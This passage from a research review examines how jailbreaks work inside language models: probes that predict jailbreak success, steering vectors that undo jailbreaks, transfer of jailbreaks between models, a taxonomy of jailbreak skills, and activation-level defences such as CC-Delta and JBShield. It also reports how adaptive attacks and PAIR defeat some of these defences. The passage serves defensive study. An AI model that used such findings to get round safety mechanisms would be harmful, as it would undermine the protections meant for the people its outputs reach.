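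When the test prompts came from attack methods used to train the probes, the probes were more than 80% accurate on the two Llama models and the Mistral model, and at least 70% accurate on Qwen and Gemma. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on the missing attack. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, and few probes got above 80%. All the probes did consistently better on the Mistral model, which has had no safety fine-tuning.

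Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that successful jailbreaks use distinct, non-linear features of the prompt. They caution that universal features may still exist but be too complex for current probes to detect.

Another possible reason the probes failed is that they learned to recognise attack methods. Some methods work far more often than others, so a probe that identified the template and predicted success from the method's usual success rate would do well on familiar attacks but have no basis for predicting whether a new one would work. Wang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in probes for harmful requests, which had learned the style of their training datasets. Testing the probes on successes and failures of a single method, where the template stays the same, would show how much of their accuracy comes from recognising the method.

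Some models also had few successful jailbreaks. Even the best method on Llama-3.2-3B worked on only about 42 of the 300 requests, so accuracy on one held-out attack is a rough estimate. The probes transferred best on the Mistral model, which also had the most successful jailbreaks. Its lack of safety training could explain this, but so could a shortage of examples from the other models.

Finally, a probe's accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off. Suppose successful prompts score about 2 and failed ones about −2, with the cut-off at 0. If a new template adds 5 to every score, successes score about 7 and failures about 3. The probe still ranks every success above every failure, but it now predicts that every attempt will succeed. If most attempts with the new template fail, its accuracy drops below 50%.

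David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones and tested them on sources left out of training. They measured AUC, which avoids the cut-off. It is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on Gemma-4-12B scored 0.74. When they added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations there, the score rose to 0.93. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. In their wider tests, asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as offering "malicious" and "benign".

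David and Fomin's results show that the same model can appear to have a shared feature or not, depending on where one reads its activations. Poor transfer by one set of probes is therefore weak evidence that no shared feature exists. These results don't contradict those of Kirch and colleagues, because David and Fomin did not try to predict whether a jailbreak succeeds.

### Steering a model with the same probes

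Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' behaviour. With a linear probe, they moved each activation against the probe's weights, $h' = h - \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A non-linear probe has no single direction to follow. For those probes they defined a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures how far the probe's output is from a target standing for a failed jailbreak, and repeatedly took a small step that reduces it:

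$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

They applied the change to every token at the model's middle layer, and kept only settings that left scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, about the same. All three kinds of probe reduced the share of harmful answers. Those with one hidden layer reduced it most, and did better than a simple round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. Pushing activations in the opposite direction nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. The features these probes found therefore affect whether a model complies.

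However, the tests used 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording, so they do not show that the same change would stop any of the 35 attacks. The results also count slightly against the idea that each attack has its own features. Kirch and colleagues had trained the probes on many attacks together, yet the probes could steer a model's answers to these plain requests, which came from a different dataset. That would be hard to explain if the probes had learned only unrelated features of individual attacks. They had probably also learned something more general about compliance, perhaps including the refusal signal.

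### Vectors that work against other jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks use the same features by trying to undo one jailbreak with a vector taken from another. They ran 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on two sizes of Vicuna, on Qwen1.5-14B and on MPT-7B. For each type that worked well on a model, they measured how the middle-layer activations at the last token of the instruction changed from the plain request to its jailbreak version. They called the average change a jailbreak vector.

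The vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions. Their cosine similarities were positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, although vectors from jailbreaks that ask for a Wikipedia article were less similar to the rest. A small example shows what a value of 0.5 can mean. Suppose one attack shifts the activations by $(1, 1, 0)$ and another shifts them by $(1, 0, 1)$. The first number is an effect that both attacks have, and each attack also has an effect of its own. Their cosine similarity is

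$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

If a defender subtracts the first vector from an activation that the second attack has shifted, the remaining shift is $(0, -1, 1)$. The subtraction removes the shared effect, but it leaves the second attack's own effect and adds a new disturbance. If the shared effect is what stops the model from refusing, the second attack should fail.

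Ball and colleagues found that subtracting a vector built from one type of jailbreak usually stopped other types too. They tested each vector on 20 examples of every type, none of which had been used to build that type's vector, and subtracted it from the activations at every token. All the examples had succeeded without steering. With steering, the average success rate across all types fell to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. A vector from a jailbreak that only imposes odd style rules, such as using no punctuation, lowered it to below 1% on all four models. A vector from machine-optimised nonsense suffixes lowered it to zero on the three models for which Ball and colleagues built one.

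A random vector of the same length also lowered the success rate, to between 57% and 71%. Evidently, any large disturbance can break many jailbreaks, and in some cases the random vector just cut the answer short. The jailbreak vectors lowered the success rate much further and usually produced a clear refusal. The averages include each vector's own type of jailbreak, but that type made up at most a twelfth of the test prompts, so it cannot account for the result.

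Adding the vectors also made the models give harmful answers to 27% to 93% of the harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, compared with 0% to 19% for the random vector. The vectors therefore contain something that affects compliance. Similarly, a defence that Assogba and colleagues built from five wrapper attacks also worked against a held-out wrapper and six re-writer attacks.

What the vectors share is less clear. Each one compares prompts that the model often answers with prompts that it mostly refuses, so each will contain the loss of refusal, whatever caused it. Subtracting any of them would then restore the refusal signal. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that four different attacks all moved activations against the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues also note that their results are consistent with a single refusal direction. If so, the attacks share an effect but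 may produce it through different features. The steering comparison used only harmful requests, so it does not show whether subtracting a vector would also make the model refuse harmless ones, such as the bake-sale notice.

### Why the attacks still look different on a plot

Ball and colleagues also plotted the shifts using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster. On the Vicuna models, neighbouring clusters tended to be similar in meaning, with personas near other personas and fictional framings near each other. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes similar plots of seven attack families on Llama-3.1-8B. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts.

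Attacks can form separate clusters and still share a feature. In the small example, both attacks change the first number by the same amount. PCA finds the directions in which data vary, so a plot of the two shifts would omit that number and show only the differences. Dang and colleagues, whose plots also include harmless prompts, say that their plots cannot establish whether the original activations contain a shared safety direction. A three-dimensional plot omits most of what a model with 4,096 numbers per token represents.

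The overlap with harmless prompts is a more practical concern, because a defender who tried to make a model forget everything in a region that an attack occupies would also affect the harmless prompts there.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

A jailbreak prompt written for one model often works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for the reason in how models represent ordinary text. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

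A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and useful). Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. They tested how well strength on one model predicted success on another, counting a success score of at least 0.5 as a successful jailbreak.

To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest. Drawing a link from each instruction to its neighbours gives one graph per model, $G$ and $G'$, and the similarity of the models is

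$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|},$$

the number of links that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, they have 50 links in common out of 150, and $m$ is about 0.33.

An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

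Angell and colleagues then tried to make models more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models agreed on about 59 of 100 neighbours, up from 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model became more effective on the model it had imitated. Part of this increase in effectiveness may come from a change in which prompts were counted, because the measure includes only prompts that are strong on the trained model and training can change that set, but the experiment is still better evidence than the correlation alone.

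The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than prompts written in a cipher. It suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Cipher prompts may also transfer less often simply because some models cannot read them.

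This research is about the same attack on different models. Selective forgetting depends on whether different attacks use the same features in one model, and attacks could transfer between models without sharing features. For example, two very similar models might have the same 33 separate weaknesses, one for each attack method. Every jailbreak would then transfer from one model to the other, but forgetting the features behind one jailbreak would not stop the other 32.

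Angell and colleagues measured similarity only on harmless instructions, so the representations that jailbreaks exploit seem connected to those that models use for ordinary text. They conclude that safety training's failure to cover unusual prompts does not fully explain jailbreaks, and they recommend classifiers outside the model. If they are right, it will be hard to remove what a persona jailbreak exploits without changing how the model handles personas in general. However, a method that finds such features in one model might find similar ones in a closely related model.

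### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked in the prompts themselves for what attacks have in common. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill here is a tactic one can describe in words. For example, two otherwise different attack methods both present a request as academic research.

One study covered 32 papers on jailbreaks from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated process compared original requests with their jailbreak versions and extracted 16,901 skills. It then compressed these into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives, and language models wrote a name and description for each. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method represents each item as a combination of a few entries from a long list, but the items are tactics in prompts rather than activations.

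To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to describe the skills in later ones. On average, five to seven primitives were enough to describe a new skill well. The quality of the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off. Dabas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

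A dictionary of 397 primitives is very flexible, though. It allows about 80 billion combinations of five, so a good match is less surprising than it sounds. The language models that write the descriptions may also put unfamiliar tricks in familiar terms. But the descriptions improved with wider coverage, which suggests that flexibility doesn't explain all the matches. It would help to know how well the same dictionary describes harmless prompts that use personas or academic framing.

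Dabas and colleagues then used the dictionary for Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which rewrites harmful requests by combining several primitives and trains the model to resist many such combinations. ASCoT made Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B more resistant to attacks not used in training, including attacks spread over several turns, while over-refusal stayed low. On most attack families, the trained open model did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data did not, and resisting attacks with many steps required training on combinations of more skills.

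ASCoT shows that training on familiar tactics can help against new combinations of them. This is encouraging for defenders, because a general increase in refusals would probably have raised over-refusal as well. But ASCoT does not identify or remove any feature, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. The model may have learned to ignore each tactic, or it may have become better at recognising the underlying harmful request.

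Attacks that fit the same description may not use the same features. Two prompts that both claim an academic purpose might affect a model through different features, depending on the rest of the text. A persona template and a string of nonsense tokens share no tactic that a person would recognise, yet both can lower the refusal signal.

### Whether the findings conflict

Kirch et al. and Ball et al. both examined activations and drew nearly opposite conclusions, which is the closest these studies come to a conflict. Angell et al. and Dabas et al. did not compare the features that different attacks change inside one model, so their results do not contradict those of Kirch et al.

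The small example shows how both could be right. Suppose the first number decides whether the model refuses. Subtracting the vector $(1, 1, 0)$ stops the second attack because the vector contains the shared effect, and its other components matter little. A probe has a harder task because it must rely on the shared effect and ignore everything else. If the third number never changed in its training prompts, the probe could not have learned to ignore it, and a new attack that changes it may throw the prediction off. Steering can therefore transfer to an attack whose success a probe fails to predict.

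The studies also selected their prompts differently. Ball and colleagues applied steering only to jailbreaks that had worked, whereas the probes were used to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. A persona template might always weaken the refusal signal, but weaken it enough only for some requests. Restoring the signal would then stop the successful attempts, even though the weakening also occurs in failed attempts and so does little to predict which ones succeed.

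The two groups used different models, and those in the steering study are older. A vector from one attack might work less well against other attacks in the models that Kirch and colleagues used. The results would contradict each other only if both groups had tested the same models and attacks, and a vector from one attack had failed to stop another.

Attacks seem to begin by changing different features and end by weakening a few common signals, probably more than one. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ in some layers, and they hypothesise that certain successful jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) report in *JPU* that various jailbreaks increasingly follow the same internal paths as plain harmful requests towards the final layers. Some convergence at that stage is expected, however,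 because every successful jailbreak ends with the model starting to comply.

The best evidence that attacks share features concerns the signals they weaken, which a defender needs to keep. There is much less evidence that different attacks share the features that weaken those signals, which are the ones a defender would want to forget. Researchers could test this with the features in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that suppress a safety feature. They could find the suppressors active under one attack, weaken them, and see whether other attacks stop working. They could also count how often the same features recur among the 225 jailbreaks that Kumar and Ahuja explained one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B. If a few features appeared in most of the explanations, forgetting them could protect against many wordings. If nearly every explanation involved different features, a defender would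 have to keep adding new attacks to the forget set, much as the *JPU* method renews its pool of attacks during training.

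## Suppressing jailbreak features while the model runs

A defender can pick features from a few known attacks, shift them, and see whether other attacks stop working too, without knowing in advance how many attacks share a feature. This is easiest to try while the model runs, because the defender can undo the change at once. Kirch and colleagues steered models this way with their probes, but only on requests without jailbreak wording. Other groups have built defences on the idea and tested them against actual jailbreaks.

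### How CC-Delta selects and shifts features

Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), a defence by Assogba and colleagues, compares the model's activations for a harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak template. It uses only the activations at the request's tokens, which in the charity example are the words that ask for the fake appeal. These words are the same in both prompts, so any difference in their activations comes from the template.

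For pair $i$, CC-Delta averages the SAE's feature strengths, $f$, over the $T_i$ tokens of the request and subtracts the jailbreak average from the plain one:

$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} f_t^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \tilde f_t^{(i)}$$

Here $f_t^{(i)}$ comes from a token in the plain request and $\tilde f_t^{(i)}$ from the matching token inside the jailbreak. Positive entries mark features that the template weakened, and negative entries mark features that it strengthened. The request has to appear almost word for word in the jailbreak, so the method can learn from wrapper attacks but not from re-writer attacks. It also cannot learn from text that follows the request, because later text does not affect the activations on earlier tokens.

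The SAEs have between 65,000 and 131,000 features, most of which are unrelated to jailbreaks. CC-Delta first drops every feature that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, assuming that such changes reflect the general format of templates. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each remaining feature. The test ranks the non-zero differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have more of the high ranks than expected by chance. With 131,000 features, a 5% cut-off would let through more than 6,000 by chance. CC-Delta therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which tightens the cut-off until false discoveries should make up no more than 5% of the features that pass.

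Each feature $j$ that passes gets a score, the standardised median shift:

$$R_j = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(d_j)|}{\mathrm{std}(d_j) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A feature scores well if the template shifts it by a similar amount in most pairs. Suppose a defender has eight pairs and three features:

| Feature | Differences in the eight pairs | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Score |
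|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 0, 2, 4, 6, 6, 6, 12, 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| C | −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, 10, 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

All seven non-zero differences for feature A are positive. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, this would happen once in 128 tries, so A passes the test. B also passes, but C fails because chance would produce a pattern like C's more than a quarter of the time. A ranks above B, although B's average shift is three times as large. Ranking by average shift alone would put B first and tie A and C.

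The defender then chooses how many of the top features to use and how strongly to shift them. While the model runs, CC-Delta encodes each activation $h$ with the SAE, adds the average difference to the chosen features, and decodes the result:

$$f' = f + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta), \qquad h' = W_d f' + b_d + e$$

$\Delta$ is the mean of all the $d^{(i)}$, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $m$ is a list with ones for the chosen features and zeros for the rest. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so CC-Delta also adds back the part the SAE missed, $e = h - (W_d f + b_d)$. With features A and B and $\alpha = 1$, the defence raises A by 2 and B by 6 at every token except the chat format's special tokens.

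### Results on known and unfamiliar attacks

Assogba and colleagues took 808 harmful requests from two public collections and used half to build the defence and half to test it. They applied twelve fixed attacks, of which six were wrappers and six were re-writers. Feature selection used only five of the wrappers, which gave 2,020 pairs. The sixth wrapper, which presents the request as an entry in a data file, and all the re-writers were held out. A thirteenth attack, PAIR, uses another language model to revise the prompt up to twenty times in response to the target's answers.

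The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, and shifted features at one middle layer in each. Two automatic judges rated how harmful the answers were, and the safety score is 100 minus their average rating. The researchers also measured damage to the model, using MMLU for knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, and a rating of how fluently the model writes. For each method, they kept the safest setting whose loss on each of these three measures stayed within a given limit.

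The main comparison is with contrastive activation addition, which averages ordinary activations over the whole prompt and shifts them by the difference of means at the same layer. This is dense steering, since nearly every number in the activation changes and nobody selects features. The paper also tested a reminder to behave responsibly, added to the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service, which blocks suspicious prompts before the model sees them. These are the safety scores over the twelve fixed attacks, with a ten-point limit on losses for the two steering methods:

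| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder | Moderation of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering on all four models, though only barely on the larger Gemma. Its gains at this limit were modest. Adding a sentence or two to the prompt worked better than CC-Delta on Llama, with almost no drawback, and the moderation service worked better on all four models. The comparison somewhat favors the moderation service, because the researchers assumed that it doesn't reduce the model's usefulness and did not count harmless prompts it might block.

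With no limit on losses, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on every model. But its fluency score fell to 0–20 out of 100, so its answers were mostly unreadable, and unreadable answers count as safe. The useful settings are less extreme.

On the held-out attacks, CC-Delta had a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than dense steering on all four models. The gap was widest on Llama, where dense steering removed most of the model's usefulness before making it safe. On the attacks used for selection, dense steering did better on the larger Gemma. CC-Delta's main advantage is therefore that it transfers better to new attacks. Steering with features chosen from five templates also reduced the success of prompts that another model had completely reworded, which supports the view that different attacks change some of the same things in the model.

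PAIR was much harder to stop. It lowered the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. Under a ten-point limit on losses, CC-Delta raised them only to between 25 and 36. Under a 25-point limit, it reached 63 to 68 on three models but only 34 on the larger Gemma. Under the same limit, dense steering reached 48 on the smaller Gemma and stayed below 28 on the other models. The moderation service scored 36 to 39, so CC-Delta beat it on three models, but only under the 25-point limit. PAIR reacts to a model's answers but does not use its activations. Assogba and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows which features the defence shifts.

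The defence weakened instruction following most. At the ten-point limit, IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points, but MMLU scores fell by less than 3. The researchers also ran about 16,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Willingness to answer them fell more slowly than instruction following did, so added suspicion of harmless users seems to be the smaller side effect.

### How many features, and which ones

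The defence usually needed tens to hundreds of features. This is evidence against a single feature controlling jailbreaks, at least among the features these SAEs provide.

On Llama, the jailbreak templates weakened all 25 top-ranked features, and 19 of them never became active in the jailbreak versions. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates. If so, CC-Delta mostly restores features that the jailbreak suppressed, which is nearly the opposite of forgetting, and deleting those features would help the attacker.

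It is hard to tell what the features represent. The top one responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, which has some connection to sensitive requests. Others have labels such as health-conscious drinks, Java programming and the German word "aus", and four have no recorded examples to derive a label from. Some may have little to do with harm. A template moves the request from the start of the user's message to somewhere in the middle, so a feature that depends on position would change in many pairs. The success against re-writer attacks makes it unlikely that all the features depend on position, but a control with harmless templates of the same length would help identify those that do.

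The researchers tested parts of the method on Llama by removing them one at a time. When they compared whole prompts instead of matching the request's tokens, the trade-off between safety and usefulness worsened and knowledge scores fell sharply. When they kept the matching but ranked features by average shift alone, the trade-off also became much worse. With both steps removed, the model became safe only when it also became useless. They then combined token matching with dense steering, and safety stopped improving however strongly they steered. They suspect that the dense vector needs information from the template's tokens, which the matching discards.

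Across 13 SAEs for the same layer of Gemma models, neither the number of active features nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted how well the defence worked.

### One constant vector

For fixed settings, the whole procedure reduces to adding one constant vector. Writing out the new activation shows this, because most of the terms cancel:

$$h' = W_d f + \alpha W_d (m \odot \Delta) + b_d + h - W_d f - b_d = h + v, \qquad v = \alpha W_d (m \odot \Delta)$$

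The vector $v$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose the decoder's direction is $(1, 0)$ for feature A and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for feature B. Shifting A by 2 and B by 6 then gives $v = 2 \times (1, 0) + 6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 4.8)$, which the defence adds to every activation at that layer. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that adding $v$ directly gives the same activations as shifting the features through the SAE, up to rounding error. Adding $v$ takes about 0.07 milliseconds per token, while running the SAE takes 13 to 29 times as long.

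The result also helps to explain the side effects on ordinary requests. The method applies the same push whether a user asks for a bake-sale notice or pastes in a jailbreak. If a jailbreak has lowered feature A by 2, the push restores it to its usual level. In an ordinary request, nothing has lowered the feature, so the push leaves it 2 too high.

Assogba and colleagues use the equivalence only to save time, but the algebra also suggests that a permanent edit could have almost the same effect as suppression. A developer could store $v$ in the model file as a constant that the layer's MLP adds to its output. The model would then give essentially the same answers as under CC-Delta, although the constant would also be added at special tokens, which CC-Delta skips. The stored constant counts as a change to the weights and CC-Delta as suppression, even though they do the same computation at all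 other tokens.

Saving a change in the weights therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has forgotten anything. The earlier layers would still compute the features, the later layers would still respond to them, and anyone with the file could undo the change by subtracting $v$. This hardly matters if users reach the model only through a company's servers, since they can remove neither a stored constant nor an intervention applied while the model runs. But if anyone can download the weights, the stored constant offers little more protection than the runtime intervention.

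### Sparse and dense steering

Before CC-Delta, the evidence was against using SAEs to steer models. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened individual features associated with refusal. This made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmful prompts, but also refuse more harmless ones and do worse on general tests.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts, such as getting a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. A judge scored the answers for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than a difference of means at both steering and detecting concepts.

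Assogba and colleagues attribute such results to the choice of features. Earlier studies steered only a handful, often chosen by automatically written labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give some independent support for this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to topics using forum posts that people had already tagged, kept those that measurably affected the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on the *AxBench* test, although prompting still did better. They tested topics, not jailbreaks, but their results show that poor feature selection explains at least part of the earlier failure.

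CC-Delta and dense steering both add one constant vector at one layer, so a dense method could match CC-Delta if it found the same vector. The SAE helps by splitting the average difference into thousands of parts, so that a statistical test can discard those that vary at random or belong to the template. Another way of filtering the difference of means might work as well. A fair comparison would give the dense method a similar filter, for example by keeping only directions where the shift is consistent across pairs.

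### Strengthening one concept and weakening another

A defence can act only when it detects a jailbreak, rather than steering the model on every prompt. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built such a defence from two directions, which they call concepts. The "toxic" concept comes from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" concept from the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. For each concept, they choose the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most, stack the differences for 30 pairs into a table, and take its first singular vector, the single direction that best accounts for them.

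JBShield treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if both concepts are active. It then strengthens the toxic concept at one layer and weakens the jailbreak concept at another:

$$h' = h + \delta_t v_t, \qquad h' = h - \delta_j v_j$$

The strength $\delta_t$ is the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along $v_t$, and $\delta_j$ is the average gap between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests along $v_j$. In the charity example, the defence would make the model represent the request as more harmful and reduce the effect of the character template. The first change repairs a signal the defender wants to keep, and the second comes close to suppressing a jailbreak feature.

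Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on five models from the Mistral, Vicuna and Llama families. With the full defence, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Mistral-7B remained the most vulnerable, as machine-optimised suffixes still succeeded 36% of the time and jailbreaks collected from the internet 24%. The average rose to 12% without the toxic step and 13% without the jailbreak step, so both contribute, but unevenly. On Mistral, removing either step raised one attack's success rate from 0% to 100%, while removing one of the steps made the optimised suffixes succeed less often.

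Those figures apply to attacks the defender already knows. JBShield computes a separate jailbreak concept for each attack method. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that this assumes the defender knows which method a prompt uses. Zhang and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks, but only for detection and only on Mistral. Accuracy was mostly above 84%, although the detector performed very poorly on one attack. The words closest to each jailbreak concept differ between methods. On Mistral, they include "character" and "persona" for a role-play attack, "decode" for an encoding attack, and "sure" for several others. This matches the finding that attacks begin by changing different features, and it may be why a separate direction for each method works well on familiar attacks.

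JBShield lowered MMLU scores by less than 2%. This mainly confirms that exam questions rarely trigger its detector, because the model runs unchanged unless the detector is triggered. A more demanding test kept a role-play template but replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. The detector correctly let through more than 90% of 850 such prompts on three models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, where it had evidently learned to respond to the template regardless of the request.

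Zhang and colleagues also tried attacks adjusted to their defence and found success rates of at most 18% on any model. Derya and Sunar later reached 53.4% against the detector alone and 30.7% against the full defence on Llama-3-8B.

### Skipping layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, act on whole layers instead of directions. They compress the activations at each layer to 20 numbers and train a probe on these to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The model then skips any layer where the probe gives a new prompt a probability above 0.7 of being a jailbreak, which they reason carries much of the jailbreak's influence. They caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognise need not be one that makes them work.

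The test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose ability to refuse had been removed, so that ordinary safety training could not account for the results. Skipping the chosen layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Skipping only the attention part of those layers blocked 61 jailbreak prompts, and the model answered 92 harmless prompts properly.

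The 78% is hard to interpret because the model cannot refuse. Such a model has few ways to fail at a harmful task other than misunderstanding it or writing badly, and the researchers counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent answers as successful blocks. They do not say how many of the 78 blocks were answers like these, or how many of the 100 prompts would have worked without the defence. The result shows that the disruption is selective, since the defence affected only six harmless prompts. But a classifier that recognised jailbreaks and then broke the model in any way would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the skipped layers contain jailbreak features.

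The classifiers also had an easy task. Their training data and the test prompts both came from collections of jailbreaks that people had shared online, and neither included machine-optimised attacks or PAIR. Most of the 22 prompts that still worked assign the model a persona and keep repeating its rules. Others may have spread their influence over several layers without pushing any single layer past the threshold.

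### Passing activations through an SAE without choosing features

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. Unlike the studies discussed so far, this one does not try to locate anything specific to jailbreaks. The only change is the loss of $e$, the part missing from the reconstruction, which CC-Delta adds back in.

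The tests covered six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and two attacks that search for a string of tokens to append to a request. The median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for GCG, which searches by following gradients, and from 19% to 10% for BEAST, which does not need gradients. Both attacks could search against the defended model, which is a tougher test than reusing old strings. On the defended Gemma 2 9B, GCG still succeeded 38% of the time when it searched this way, compared with 9% for strings optimised on the ordinary version.

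The protection was stronger when the SAE kept fewer features. On Gemma 2 9B, strings made for the ordinary model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE used about 11 features per token, and 21% when it used about 310. The SAE's position also mattered, with the strings succeeding 0.9% of the time when it was at layer 5 and 51% when it was at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues also found that each step of the gradient search became more like the previous one, and the search ended with worse strings. They conclude that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that leaves the attacker fewer directions to exploit.

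A simpler explanation is that optimised strings depend on fine details of the activations, so any loss of detail would disrupt them. Ball and colleagues found that even a random vector stopped some jailbreaks. Replacing $e$ with random noise of the same size would show whether the sparse features themselves matter.

Saiyed and colleagues listed the most active SAE features for each attack string and measured the overlap between lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. Attack strings had an average overlap of 0.36 with one another and 0.09 with random text. They infer from this that attacks converge on a common set of features. However, the random texts overlapped with one another by 0.33, almost as much. The comparison therefore shows that attack strings activate different features from random text, but not that attack strings are unusually similar to one another.

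Reconstruction can also weaken a model's existing safeguards. Adding the SAE raised the share of plain harmful requests that Llama 8B answered from 19% to 26%, although it lowered the share for the other five models. On 1,500 jailbreak prompts from existing collections, the measured benefit depended on the judge. The average success rate fell from 23% to 16% under one classifier and from 45% to 41% under another, but a simple check for refusal phrases showed no improvement.

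## Removing jailbreak features from the weights

Suppression only has to work while it is switched on. To make a model forget a jailbreak feature, a developer has to find the parameters that carry it, change them, and leave the rest of the model working. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, write these demands as two conditions on the edited weights $\theta$:

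$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

The first condition limits the loss of abilities the model should keep, compared with the original weights $\theta_0$. In the second, $M_f$ measures the unwanted ability when the tester asks for it in format $f$. The tester measures this after an attacker has made some change $a$ to the weights and the developer has rounded them for release ($\mathrm{cast}$).

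Proud and Fram wanted to remove abilities such as programming in Perl, but their conditions also apply to jailbreaks if $f$ ranges over ways of wording a harmful request. Because the second condition uses a maximum, a single wording that still works violates it, however low the average success rate is.

### Turning a direction into a weight change

If the defender already knows the feature's direction, the simplest edit is a projection. Subtracting $(\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$ from an activation removes the direction while the model runs, and a developer can apply the same operation once to the matrices that write into the activations. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ProFS that does this for toxic language, removing several directions at a time:

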